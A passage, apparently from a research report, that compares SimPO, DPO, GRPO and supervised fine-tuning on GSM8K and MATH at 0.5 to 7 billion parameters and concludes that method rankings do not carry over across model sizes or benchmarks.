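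At 7 billion parameters, however, the same settings gave SimPO the best score, 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. This was partly because SimPO's answers followed the required format more reliably. On MATH, a harder test, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another, although they had differed by 19 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters. The ranking of methods at one model size and on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to their ranking at another size or on another benchmark.

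Sampling during training helped at 1.5 billion parameters, where a version of GRPO reached 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning. However, it took about six times as long. At 0.5 billion parameters, it used 46 times as much compute and scored slightly below DPO. The 20-loss comparison did not include DFT, NCA, QRPO or MC-PO, so it does not show whether better handling of the sum over all responses improves on a well-tuned DPO run.
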